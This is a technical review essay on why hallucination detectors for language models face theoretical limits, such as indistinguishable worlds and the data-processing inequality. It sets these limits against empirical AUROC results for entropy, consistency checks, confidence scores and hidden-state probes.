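These collections are all uncountable, because every countable collection of infinite languages already allows generation with finitely many errors. The results also don't directly concern detection, but Karbasi and colleagues suggest a similar relaxation for detectors. A detector would only have to determine whether the density of false statements in G exceeds some threshold c.

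Asking only whether the density of false statements exceeds a threshold would help with some collections and not with others. If at most one statement is false, the density is zero for any infinite G, so the answer is always "no" and detection is trivial. In the machine example, however, a model that generates every number is wrong about half of them if the machine breaks down and none if it doesn't. For any threshold below 50%, the relaxed question is therefore equivalent to the original one, and the adversary's strategy still works.

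### Prior knowledge about the facts

Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, ask when an algorithm trained only on true statements can learn a model that rarely hallucinates. They show that the data alone may not be enough even when there are only two models to choose from. Suppose there are two possible worlds, each with 100 true statements, and only one statement is true in both. The training data repeat only this shared statement. The algorithm must choose between a model that generates each statement of the first world equally often and one that does the same for the second. Whichever it chooses, an adversary can make the other world the true one, and 99% of the model's output is then false.

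An algorithm free to produce any model could simply repeat the shared statement and never hallucinate. To rule out such trivial solutions, Wu and colleagues also require the model to be as informative as the source of the data, for example by putting as much probability on new statements. They prove that an algorithm can meet both requirements if it knows in advance that the set of facts belongs to a collection with finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of statements for which the candidate worlds include every combination of true and false. If it is d, the number of examples needed for a hallucination rate below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, is at most on the order of

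(d · log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε

The algorithm keeps every candidate world that contains all the training examples. It then picks the most informative model whose hallucination rate would be at most ε in each of these worlds. It requires no labels, but it takes too much computation to be practical.

Both collections on which the detector failed have a VC dimension of 1, so for any two statements, some combination of true and false never occurs. In the machine example, no candidate has the machine running on day 5 but not on day 3. In the collection where at most one statement is false, no two statements are both false. So for both collections, an algorithm can learn an informative model with a low hallucination rate from true examples alone, even though no detector can determine from true examples whether an arbitrary model ever hallucinates.

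For the machine, the learner can use an even stricter rule and accept only statements that are true in every remaining world, so it never accepts a falsehood. If the latest day mentioned so far is day 40, it accepts everything up to day 40 and nothing after. After 300 random examples, there is at least a 95% chance that it wrongly rejects no more than 1% of the true statements the source produces. This guarantee covers individual statements after a known number of examples, although judging a whole model is impossible for this collection even in the limit.

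The same caution doesn't work if at most one statement is false. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that must never accept a falsehood but may miss a small share of the truths. The learners see true examples and can ask whether any statement they choose is true. Hanneke and colleagues prove that such learners can still fail when there are infinitely many statements and at most one is false. Any statement a learner has neither seen nor asked about might be the false one, so the learner has to reject every such statement. If the source draws evenly from a billion true statements, a learner that has seen or asked about only a thousand will reject nearly all of them.

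Wu and colleagues' algorithm avoids this problem because it is allowed to hallucinate occasionally. If at most one of 1,000 unchecked statements is false, the algorithm can choose among them uniformly at random and be wrong at most 0.1% of the time. But this guarantee depends on knowing that at most one is false, which the true examples cannot establish.

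## Why signals from one source cannot separate two worlds that look alike

The argument for a single source comes from basic statistics. Suppose a statement is true in world A and false in world B, and everything a detector observes has the same distribution in both. The detector must then raise an alarm equally often in both worlds, say 30% of the time. Its false-alarm rate in world A is therefore 30%, and its miss rate in world B is 70%. Whatever the alarm rate, these two error rates sum to 1, so the detector is wrong at least half the time in at least one of the worlds.

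A language model's own signals meet this condition if the weights and the prompt are the same in both worlds, as in the earlier example where only the title of Kalai's dissertation changed. No detector that uses only these signals can then guarantee a correct verdict in both worlds.

### When the worlds look slightly different

Suppose an observation z has probability P_A(z) in world A and P_B(z) in world B, and the detector raises an alarm with probability a(z) when it sees z. Its false-alarm rate is Σ P_A(z) · a(z) and its miss rate is Σ P_B(z) · (1 − a(z)), so

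false-alarm rate + miss rate = 1 − Σ (P_B(z) − P_A(z)) · a(z)

The total is smallest if the detector always raises an alarm when z is more likely in world B and never does otherwise. The sum on the right then equals the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions, the measure Kalai and Vempala use for miscalibration. For any detector, then,

false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − TV(P_A, P_B)

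If two cases are equally likely, the lowest possible average error in telling them apart is (1 − TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of observations in the two cases. At a distance of 0, the best detector is no better than a coin toss. Perfect detection requires a distance of 1, which means that no observation can occur in both cases. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, uses this bound to show the limits of what a monitor can detect from the variables and records it receives. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, derives an equivalent formula for tools that try to recognize AI-written text.

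The same bound applies to groups of answers when P_A is the distribution for a model's true answers and P_B is the distribution for its false ones. For example, a detector might sample ten answers to each question and record how well they agree.

| Agreement | True answers | False answers |
|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 30% |
| Medium | 30% | 30% |
| Low | 10% | 40% |

The total variation distance is half of (0.3 + 0 + 0.3), or 0.3, so the false-alarm and miss rates must sum to at least 70%. A detector that flags only low agreement has a false-alarm rate of 10% and a miss rate of 60%. If it also flags medium agreement, the rates are 40% and 30%. Both rules reach the 70% minimum, so the choice between them depends on which kind of mistake is worse.

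Real signals can be weaker than this. Villani and colleagues found a median gap of 0.10 for entropy, and at that gap a detector with a single threshold can't get the sum of its error rates below 90%.

### Computing more from the same observation

According to the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, no score computed from an observation can add information about the truth. Let Y be the truth of a statement, Z the observation and T a score computed from Z, perhaps with the help of random numbers. The mutual information I(Y; Z) is the average reduction in uncertainty about Y from learning Z, measured in bits. The theorem is that

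I(Y; T) ≤ I(Y; Z)

To prove it, we can count the information in Z and T together in two ways:

I(Y; Z) + I(Y; T | Z) = I(Y; T) + I(Y; Z | T)

Once Z is known, the score T adds no information about Y, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right can't be negative, so the inequality follows. Total variation distance can't grow either, because any alarm rule based on T is also a rule based on Z.

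However, a score can lose information. If half the answers in the table are false, the three levels of agreement carry about 0.11 bits of information about whether an answer is true, out of a possible 1 bit. Merging medium and low agreement reduces this to about 0.07 bits and lowers the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.65. A detector using the merged score can no longer flag 40% of the false answers while flagging only 10% of the true ones.

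The inequality applies to any number of scores, since T can be a list of them. Combining scores can still help, because each may discard a different part of the observation. Suppose a model's true answers are always consistent and have high token probabilities. Of its false answers, 40% vary from one attempt to the next but have high token probabilities, 40% are consistent but have low token probabilities, and 20% look exactly like the true ones. A consistency score or a token-probability score alone catches 40% of the false answers, and both together catch 80%, but no calculation based on the two scores can distinguish the remaining 20% from the true answers.

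Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, studied this kind of combination on seven datasets. In most of their tests, they drew ten answers per question and grouped them by meaning. Depending on the dataset, all the answers had the same meaning in 39–99% of hallucinations, so the entropy of the groups was zero. Token probabilities often helped in these cases. On six of the seven datasets, the median token-based uncertainty was higher for hallucinations than for correct answers. But 21–56% of the single-meaning hallucinations had lower token-based uncertainty than the median correct answer, so this signal missed them too.

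Token probabilities can add information here because ten answers only roughly summarize the distribution they come from. If a model gives one answer with probability 0.98, ten samples will all agree about 82% of the time, and the measured entropy will then be zero, just as if the probability were 1. The token probabilities can show the difference directly.

Pawar and colleagues got the best results from a classifier trained on both kinds of signal in nearly half of their comparisons. In others, the combination did worse than a simpler score. On questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, a token-based score for GPT-5.4 had an AUROC of 0.745, while the best combined classifier had 0.678. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, which limits what an ideal use of the observation can achieve, because a classifier trained on about 200 examples may be far from ideal.

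### Adding judges

The same reasoning applies when several models pass messages to one another. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares a model that reads the full context C with a model that reads only a message M computed from C. An ideal reader of C can't do worse than a reader of M, because it could compute M itself and use it the same way.

Real models make mistakes when they read, so extra judges may still help. *PACE* (2026) notes that the comparison assumes a fixed budget of reasoning tokens and a single model whose reasoning doesn't get worse as its context grows. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) similarly notes the assumption that the single model uses its context perfectly, and reports that the ranking reversed in experiments where researchers heavily corrupted the context. Two judges that read the same answer may notice different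 contradictions, and a vote can cancel out some of their mistakes.

A vote can't separate two worlds that look the same to every judge. Suppose three judges each flag an answer with probability 0.8, independently of one another, in both worlds. A majority then flags it with probability 0.896. Compared with using a single judge, voting raises the false-alarm rate from 80% to 89.6% in the world where the answer is true, and lowers the miss rate from 20% to 10.4% in the world where it is false. The majority verdict is more consistent from one vote to the next than a single judge's verdict, but the two error rates still sum to 1.

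*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tests whether a better judge can make up for missing evidence. In one case, a system had searched for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house and replied that the passages it found didn't provide enough information. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also had the passages, it flagged the reply because one passage gave a price range.

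On a larger dataset, each of three judges had two error rates that summed to 83–87% without the source text and 41–45% with it. The best judge without the source did much worse than the worst judge with it, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. These tests measure faithfulness to a source text more than truth about the world, but the judges face the same limit, because without the source, an answer that contradicts it can look identical to one that doesn't.

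Error rates like these also show the minimum information the judges had. A sum of 83% requires a total variation distance of at least 0.17, so even the bare answers carried some evidence. But a detector that performs at chance level doesn't prove that the signals are uninformative, because it may be ignoring useful information.

### Mason and Anand's theorems

Mason and Anand apply the two-world argument first to a model and then to a supervisor who trains it. Their example is the question "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" An honest model should report the conclusion in world A, where the study exists, and decline to answer in world B, where neither the researcher nor the study exists.

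Theorem 1 concerns a model that sees only the query q. Its policy π(r | q) is the probability that it gives response r. A policy is honest with margin ε if it answers correctly with probability at least 1 − ε when a correct answer exists, and abstains with at least that probability when none does. The theorem is that no policy can be honest in both worlds if ε is below 0.5.

The policy doesn't depend on the world, so it would have to give the correct answer with probability at least 1 − ε and also abstain with probability at least 1 − ε. These are different responses, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, but with ε = 0.1 they would have to add up to at least 1.8.

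In the second theorem, the model can also read retrieved documents, so it could in principle behave differently in the two worlds. A supervisor rewards its answers during training. If the supervisor can check an answer within a budget B, it learns whether the answer is right. Otherwise, it sees only the question and the answer.

Mason and Anand then suppose that some plausible answer about the Yamamoto study would take more than B to check in either world. The supervisor observes the same thing in both worlds, so it gives the same reward, and the model's weights change in the same way. They conclude that no learning algorithm can teach the model to give this answer in world A, where it may be correct, and to abstain in world B (Theorem 2).

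A lemma extends the result to layers of judges. If each judge receives only what the previous one passes on, its observation is a function of the previous judge's observation. Two worlds that look alike to the first judge therefore look alike to all the others, so adding another layer doesn't help. This is an application of the data-processing inequality.

Mason and Anand exempt systems in which a second judge rereads the original answer. Such a judge avoids any information loss caused by the first judge's summary. But if the answer is the same in both worlds, the second judge still can't tell from it which world is real.

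### What the theorems assume

Theorem 2 assumes the most important part of its conclusion. Mason and Anand define its "hallucination regime" as a situation in which the supervisor observes the same thing in both worlds, and the rest of the proof follows from that. The computer-checked proof, written in the language Lean, also assumes that the supervisor cannot tell the two worlds apart. Mason and Anand acknowledge that their results depend on the definitions and that whether these describe real systems is a separate question.

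The Lean proof establishes that the weight updates are identical in both worlds. The further claim that the model can't learn to behave honestly "follows informally", but this step has a gap, because identical updates preserve any existing difference in behavior. For example, if a model starts out giving the answer when its documents contain the Yamamoto study and abstaining when they don't, zero updates in both worlds will leave it honest.

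Training on other questions can also help. The supervisor could reward the model for relying on its documents when answers are easy to check, and the model might then rely on them for the Yamamoto study too. The proof covers only the updates caused by one uncheckable answer, so it doesn't rule this out.

If the policy is the same in both worlds of Theorem 1, publishing token entropy along with a model's text can't separate them. Mason and Anand propose that providers do this, and they present it as an escape from the impossibility. But token entropy, like the text, depends only on the query and the weights. The same policy gives the same probabilities for a query, and therefore the same entropy.

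In the more detailed part of their argument, they propose outside information as a way around Theorem 1 and entropy as a way around Theorem 2. Entropy can help with Theorem 2 if the model's documents differ between the two worlds, because the model may then be more certain in one world than in the other. If the documents are the same, the entropy is the same too. In their experiment, entropy detected fabrications better than chance, but this doesn't contradict Theorem 1 because the experiment compared different questions and never the same question in two worlds.

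The distinction between text and probabilities is also less sharp than the theorems suggest, because a supervisor who can repeat a question can estimate the probability of each answer from how often it appears. With 100 independent answers, the standard error is at most five percentage points. In Mason and Anand's formal setup, the supervisor sees only one response, and their lemma does not allow further questions to the model. Yet they describe the entropy of repeated answers, grouped by meaning, as a text-based method.

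A supervisor who sees only text can sample answers repeatedly to learn much of what exported token probabilities would show. This substitute is imperfect because rare answers may never appear in the sample, the exact wording of long answers seldom repeats, and a provider can configure a model to give the same answer every time.

### Training makes the weights depend on the world

The main reply to the two-world argument is that a model's weights would usually differ between the two worlds. If Dr. Yamamoto's study exists, other papers may cite it and databases may list it, and some of this text may end up in the training data. A model trained in the world without the study would not see that text, so it would have different weights, and its signals could differ too. Mason and Anand's Theorem 1 rules this out by using the same policy for both worlds.

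There is evidence that models retain this kind of information. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) identified internal features of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, that distinguish entities the model knows from those it doesn't. Some respond to Sony or the Galapagos Islands, and others to the "Glibberthorn plant", which doesn't exist. A detector could use such features to flag a question about an invented researcher without consulting any source outside the model.

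Suppose people ask a model about 1,000 real studies and 1,000 invented ones, and a detector uses the model's hidden states to classify each study as familiar or unfamiliar.

| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Real studies | 800 | 200 |
| Invented studies | 100 | 900 |

A detector that flags every unfamiliar study is right 85% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 20% and a miss rate of 10%. These error rates sum to 30%, far below the 100% in the two-world argument. But when an obscure real study and an invented one are both unfamiliar, the detector treats them identically, so its error rates on that pair still sum to 100%. Its average accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that it is right about any particular unfamiliar study.

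Even a slight dependence on the world can be useful if the detector has enough observations. Suppose a model gives a certain answer 60% of the time if trained in the world where the answer is true, and 50% of the time if trained in the other world. The best detector's error rates sum to 90% with one response, but to only about 31% with 100 responses. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) explains, in reviewing work on AI-written text, that the number of independent samples needed for reliable detection grows in proportion to 1/δ², where δ is the total variation distance for one sample. If δ is zero, no number of samples makes detection reliable.

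The data-processing inequality applies to training too. Information about a fact passes from the world to the training data, then to the weights, and then to the model's signals and a detector's scores. If the training data carry no information about the fact, nothing later in the chain can supply it. Two examples are the birthday of a stranger who never came up in training and a coin toss after training ends. For facts like these, the signals fail on average as well as in the worst case. The result of a later election is different, because polls in the training data might provide some evidence.

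A signal that a name is familiar also differs from a signal that a claim is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect how a model recalls knowledge. A falsehood that has little connection with what the model has learned about the subject may leave a distinctive trace. But if the model recalls a false association in much the same way as a true one, the internal states may look alike. For example, when a model credits a famous scientist with a colleague's discovery, both names may be familiar to it, and it may show no sign of uncertainty.

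*D-Score* (2026) builds this distinction into its definition of an internal hallucination. A text qualifies only if it contains an unsupported claim that an ideal detector with access to the model's hidden states would rate as unlikely to be true. The paper's detection method is designed for these cases, not for falsehoods that the model produces with no internal sign of uncertainty.

### Guarantees and averages

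The two-world argument is compatible with the success of practical detectors. It shows that any detector is wrong in some world consistent with its observations, but a practical detector only has to be right in the actual world, about most of the answers people check. Karbasi and colleagues also define detection more strictly, as success in every case.

*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves a theorem about calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The proof compares two worlds in which the model's outputs are the same, but the gap is zero in one and as large as possible in the other. An auditor who has no correct answers to compare the outputs with must give the same estimate of the gap in both worlds, so the estimate must be far off in at least one. This applies to repeated answers, judges without correct labels and any other signal computed from fixed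 weights.

Wang says the auditor's worst-case error is at least one half, which is too high for most models because accuracy can't go below 0% or above 100%. If a model reports a confidence of 0.8 for every answer, its calibration error is 0 if 80% of the answers are right and 0.8 if none are. An auditor who can't tell these worlds apart must misestimate the calibration error by at least 0.4 in one of them. For models that always report the same confidence, this minimum ranges from 0.25 to 0.5 depending on the confidence, so the argument still holds, but with a smaller bound.

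Wang goes too far in concluding from this theorem that a model's own report of its hallucination rate contains no information. On MMLU, a test of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, the confidence of three models correlated with their accuracy, with coefficients between 0.55 and 0.95. Confidence was therefore informative about which answers were right, even though no calculation on the outputs alone could guarantee an accurate estimate of the error rate.

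A similar disagreement exists about how often models must hallucinate. Earlier proofs show that every computable language model must make some errors. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that the probability of an error can nevertheless be made negligible with enough training data of good enough quality. This result is about producing falsehoods rather than detecting them, but the logic is the same, because errors that are certain to exist may still be rare among the questions people ask.

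Consulting more sources doesn't by itself guarantee detection. The bound in *Blind to What They Can Fix* covers everything the monitor receives, including reference records. Karpowicz gives the example of a document that wrongly states that water boils at 100°C at every altitude. A model that repeats this about the summit of Everest is wrong, since water boils there at about 70°C, but its answer would match the document in a detector that relied on both. Detection depends on whether the combined evidence would look different if the statement were false, and a single source can sometimes meet that condition when two others don't.

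A detector's average success also depends on how common falsehoods are. In the example of the 2,000 studies, 900 of the 1,100 flagged studies are invented, so about 82% of flags are correct. If only one question in 100 were about an invented study, the same detector would flag 90 invented studies and 1,980 real ones in every 10,000 questions, and only about 4% of flags would be correct. Schnell makes the same point about AI-text detectors, whose error rates can stay fixed while the chance that a positive result is correct changes greatly.

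## What a model's own signals catch and what they miss

On realistic factual questions, detectors that use a model's own confidence mostly have an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85. Yona and colleagues found this range when they reviewed published results across methods, models and tasks. They use semantic entropy, the spread of repeated answers grouped by meaning, as one reference point. Farquhar and colleagues presented it in *Nature* in 2024 with an average AUROC of 0.79 over 30 pairings of a model with a task, and later studies often use it as a baseline. The best signal for GPT-4 on medical questions also reached 0.79, but the AUROC for GPT-4o-mini on biographies was only 0.68 to 0.72.

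Yona and colleagues also simulated how many right answers a system would lose by using such scores to avoid errors. They generated 25,000 artificial answers, a quarter of them wrong, and gave them well-calibrated confidence scores with an AUROC of 0.71. The system could avoid errors only by withholding the answers with the lowest scores. To cut wrong answers from 25% to 5% of all questions, it had to withhold 52% of the right answers too. Out of 100 questions, that would leave about 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so about one in eight of the remaining answers would be wrong. At an AUROC of 0.85, the system would lose about 28% of its right answers, and the loss would fall below 5% only at 0.95 or higher.

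The number of right answers lost depends on how the simulated scores overlap. Suppose instead that 80% of a model's errors score lower than any right answer, and the other 20% have the same distribution of scores as right answers. The AUROC is then 0.9, and the system can cut errors from 25% to 5% without losing any right answers, but cutting them further means losing many. Real errors seem to partly fit this pattern, because some are much easier to catch than others.

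None of these measurements can confirm or refute the theorems, which are about guarantees. An AUROC measures how well one method performs on one model and one set of questions.

### Stated confidence and token entropy

Mason and Anand put 200 questions to four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo-3, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral. Of the 100 questions that had answers, 80 covered geography, science, history and mathematics, and 20 had true answers that sound false, such as that wombat droppings are cube-shaped. The other 100 had no answer. They were about invented people and papers, events that never happened, future or private matters, and made-up citations. The right response to these was to decline, and hedging before making something up counted as wrong.

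Grading the 800 responses was itself a detection problem. Mason and Anand's first grader, which matched text strings, was right only 68.8% of the time. They replaced it with one that combined matching with verdicts from Qwen3, one of the models being tested. Mason then graded a random sample of 80 responses and agreed with 75 of the verdicts.

On these questions, the models' stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.28 to 0.36, so treating high confidence as a warning would have scored 0.64 to 0.72. Mason and Anand attribute this to training that rewards fluent text, since an invention can be more fluent than an accurate account of something obscure. The choice of questions probably matters too, because half were traps. Wang found that confidence and accuracy rose together on an ordinary multiple-choice test.

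Mason and Anand's AUROC of 0.757 measures how well token entropy separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones, not right responses from wrong ones. Before any checking, 75.8% of the 800 responses were acceptable, so only about 194 were wrong. At least 206 of the 400 responses to unanswerable questions must therefore have been proper refusals, which the AUROC counts the same as fabrications. The paper is also inconsistent about whether fabrications have high or low entropy. Its sample traces show high entropy, but a caption on the overall distributions describes it as lower than for answerable questions.

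A second test is closer to how someone would use a detector. In it, an operator can check only 10%, 20% or 30% of the responses and replaces each fabrication they find with a refusal. The table shows the resulting accuracy for different ways of choosing which responses to check. The first and last rows are calculated from the starting accuracy of 75.8%, assuming that a check fixes any error it finds.

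| What the operator checks first | 10% checked | 20% checked | 30% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random responses | 78.2% | 80.6% | 83.1% |
| Long responses | 79.2% | 82.8% | 87.6% |
| Responses that token entropy marks as suspect | 81.7% | 86.7% | 90.2% |
| The same, with a lookup for citations | 81.1% | 87.7% | 91.8% |
| Errors only (a perfect detector) | 85.8% | 95.8% | 100% |

With 80 checks, choosing answers by entropy finds about 47 errors, choosing by length about 27, and choosing at random about 19. Entropy is useful but far from perfect. Length is hardly better than chance when the fewest checks are allowed.

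Entropy fails on citations because real ones tend to have higher entropy than invented ones. A model can produce something like "Smith et al., 2024" with low entropy, but the details of a real reference are harder to get right. A detector that treats high entropy as suspect will therefore flag the real citations first. Mason and Anand also expect entropy to become less useful as models learn to decline more often, because confident refusals and confident correct answers both have low entropy.

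### Errors that a model repeats

Consistency checks miss errors that a model repeats every time. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan and colleagues (2026) measured the extent of this problem in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They asked each question three times and counted a hallucination when none of the three answers was right. One model said all three times that Masahito Noto, a footballer, plays baseball. Consistency checks can catch errors when the answers vary, as when a model asked who composed *The Mission* named James Horner once and The Doors another time, instead of Ennio Morricone.

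Darshan and colleagues called an error repeated if most of the answers matched and varying otherwise. They then used disagreement among the answers as a detector. These are the results on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions:

| Model | Share of errors that are repeated | AUROC on repeated errors | AUROC on varying errors | AUROC on all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | 77% | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
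| Qwen2.5 7B | 77% | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Dream 7B | 30% | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The last column averages the two columns before it, weighted by how common each kind of error is. Disagreement is no better at detecting either kind of error in Dream than in LLaDA, but Dream's overall AUROC is much higher because fewer of its errors are repeated. A single AUROC for a consistency check may therefore reflect the model's mix of errors more than the quality of the detector. Across all three question sets, repeated errors made up between 16% and 77% of all errors.

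Darshan and colleagues acknowledge that the split is partly circular, because agreement defines the two groups and then serves as the detector. They therefore kept the groups fixed and tried other measures, such as how much the full responses differed in wording or meaning. Repeated errors were still harder to detect for every model and question set, but the gap in AUROC shrank from 0.35–0.46 to 0.08–0.29.

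They also tested a detector that doesn't compare answers. LLaDA and Dream are diffusion models, which fill in a masked text over many steps instead of writing from left to right. A classifier based on when each word of a single answer became fixed, and with what confidence, detected repeated errors with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.79. So the way an answer is generated can help detect repeated errors that agreement between answers doesn't reveal.

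Whether an error repeats depends on the model as well as the question. LLaDA and Dream both hallucinated on 347 questions. On 181 of these, LLaDA repeated its error while Dream's answers varied, and the reverse happened on 17.

Asking a question again in the same words is also a rather weak test of consistency. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) instead reworded the prompt or shuffled its examples or answer options. They tested 16 older models on multiple-choice questions. For the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, accuracy on the medical benchmark Med-HALT was about 35% however the options were ordered, but the model's choice changed on 61% of the questions. Much of its apparent knowledge therefore depended on the layout of the question.

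Other errors persisted through every change. On a question about a pregnant woman who might have Lyme disease, the base version of Llama 3 8B chose different drugs as the order of the options changed, but the version trained to follow instructions always chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. Most errors on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions, persisted in this way, whereas many of the answers on Med-HALT looked like guesses.

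Ganesh and colleagues then tested four simple detectors on three benchmarks. For each model, they compared the average scores of right and wrong answers, and of answers that stayed the same and answers that changed when the prompt did. The difference between stable and changing answers was statistically significant in 11 of the 12 combinations of detector and benchmark, but the difference between right and wrong answers was significant in only six, none of them on TruthfulQA.

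Ganesh and colleagues conclude that these techniques detect consistency rather than correctness. That conclusion is too strong, because six of the 12 results were significant and, as they note, averaging can hide predictive power. But the result on TruthfulQA is what we would expect if detectors respond to misconceptions that are common in the training data much as they do to facts.

### Confidence after further training

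The training that turns a base model into an assistant can make its errors harder to detect. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions on about 22,000 factual questions. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the answer, and called an error confident if that mean was at least 0.95.

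The base models made between 38 and 104 confident errors each, and the instruction-tuned versions made 10 to 35 times as many. That multiplier exaggerates the harm to a detector, because the number of confident right answers rose too. The share of confident answers that were wrong is a better measure, and it rose from about 3–4% to 10–26%. Accepting every answer with confidence above 0.95 would have been fairly safe with the base models, but not with most of the instruction-tuned versions.

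Part of the increase came from the chat format, but three of the tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models when Huang and colleagues gave both the same plain prompts. The number also grew with each stage of training in the released versions of one model, Tülu 3. Its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, made 63 confident errors. This rose to 258 after training on example answers, 621 after training on preferences between answers, and 852 after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards.

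Huang and colleagues attribute confident errors to the objective in preference training, which always rewards a larger gap between the preferred answer and the rejected one, even when the model has no knowledge that supports either. Capping this reward reduced confident errors by up to 35% compared with the usual method in a long training run, but by only about 2% after a single pass through the data.

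Confident errors also tend to repeat. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to each question, Mistral-7B reproduced its confident errors about 68% of the time and Qwen3-8B about 72%. The researchers then tested how well several signals separated 500 confident errors from 500 confident correct answers.

| Signal | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.535 | 0.516 |
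| Probability of the answer | 0.661 | 0.723 |
| Entropy of the final next-token distribution | 0.686 | 0.732 |

Agreement was almost useless, but the entropy still carried some information that ten samples are too few to show. The test is deliberately hard because it excludes every error the model was unsure about, so we can infer little from these values about detection in general. The exact figures for agreement may also be unreliable, because the paper reports an AUROC of 0.52 alongside near-perfect values on two other measures of detection, which are incompatible with it.

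In practice, entropy helped only a little. About 75% of Mistral's confident answers were right. Withholding the 20% with the highest entropy raised accuracy on the rest to 78%, whereas a perfect detector would have raised it to 93%.

### Errors that survive changes to the input

Some blind spots can be worked out in advance. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, study models that read charts. A common check is to redraw a chart in different colors and styles and see whether the model's answer changes. If the model reads values 5 too high in every style, its answer won't change, and the check will miss the error.

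Khanbayov and Kurban propose changing the data as well, in a way that should change the answer by a known amount. Doubling every value should double the reading, and adding 10 to every value should raise the reading by 10. The table shows what happens with a bar whose true value is 20.

| Model's error | Original reading | Data doubled: actual and expected reading | 10 added: actual and expected reading |
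|---|---|---|---|
| Reads 5 too high | 25 | 45, expected 50 | 35, expected 35 |
| Reads 10% too high | 22 | 44, expected 44 | 33, expected 32 |

Each edit exposes one of the errors and misses the other. In general, let a be the true answer, e(a) the model's reading and φ(a) the correct answer after the edit. The error is invisible exactly when

e(φ(a)) = φ(e(a))

that is, when it makes no difference whether the error or the edit comes first. Restyling leaves the correct answer alone, so φ(a) = a and the equation holds for every error that doesn't depend on style. For errors of the form e(a) = αa + β, doubling leaves a mismatch of β, and adding 10 leaves a mismatch of 10(α − 1), ignoring signs. Both are zero only if β = 0 and α = 1, which means that the reading is right. The two edits together therefore expose every error of this form.

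This is a guarantee about one class of errors, provided the model misreads both charts in the same way. Real models don't always do so, so Khanbayov and Kurban also measured detection. In 900 tests of a 7-billion-parameter model, they found 97 wrong answers that stayed largely stable across eight restyled charts. They set each detector to flag about 14% of right answers. Flagging answers at random at that rate would catch about 14% of the errors. Token probability caught 26% of the stable errors, and editing the data caught 54%. Agreement between repeated answers caught 23% and semantic entropy 26%, but these two were tested on only 39 of the errors.

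Confused labels are harder to detect, because if a model always mistakes A for B and B for A, swapping those two labels on the chart will not reveal the error. On 150 charts with six categories, moving every label one place along flagged 66 answers, compared with 8 for a swap. Khanbayov and Kurban present this eightfold improvement as a match for their theory, in which a swap misses 48 of the 720 possible ways to permute six labels and the full rotation misses 6. But if all permutations are equally likely, those counts imply detection rates of 93% and 99%, so the match between the two eightfold ratios looks like a coincidence.

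Unlike restyling, these edits require the data behind the chart, and anyone who has the data could usually calculate the right answer directly. So the method is more useful for testing a model than for checking its answer about an unfamiliar chart. Khanbayov and Kurban also tried it on 300 real charts, using another model to extract the data. When they doubled the values, GPT-4o's answers failed to double in 47.5% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 22%. As with the three birthdays, a mismatch shows that at least one answer is wrong but not which one.

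### Probes of hidden states

A model's hidden states can contain information about its errors that doesn't show up in repeated answers. Huang and colleagues trained linear probes on equal numbers of right and wrong confident answers from versions of Mistral-7B. The probes had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the layer and version, compared with 0.535 for agreement among ten answers on a similar task.

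One very simple kind of probe averages the hidden states for true answers and for false answers separately, then uses the difference between the two averages as a direction. It scores a new answer by how closely its hidden state lines up with that direction. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tried this probe with Llama-3.3-70B and got a perfect AUROC of 1.00 on two popular benchmarks, HaluEval and MedHallu.

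That result reflects the benchmarks more than the model. Four of the six benchmarks in their study put both a correct answer and a hallucinated one into the prompt, so the hidden states can encode differences in wording instead of knowledge stored in the model. On HaluEval, a program that compared only the wording of the two answers, without using a model, had an AUROC of 0.98. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own probe, DRIFT, scored 0.96 on HaluEval in its usual form. When the model wrote its answers freely, the score dropped to 0.62.

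They compared 22 detectors. The table shows some of their results for Llama-3.3-70B on the three benchmarks least affected by this problem. It includes the classifier by Azaria and Mitchell, which Karbasi and colleagues cite as a successful use of labeled examples.

| Detector | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell's probe | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| DRIFT, a probe of changes between layers | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
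| Contradictions among ten repeated answers | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Wording alone, no model | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |

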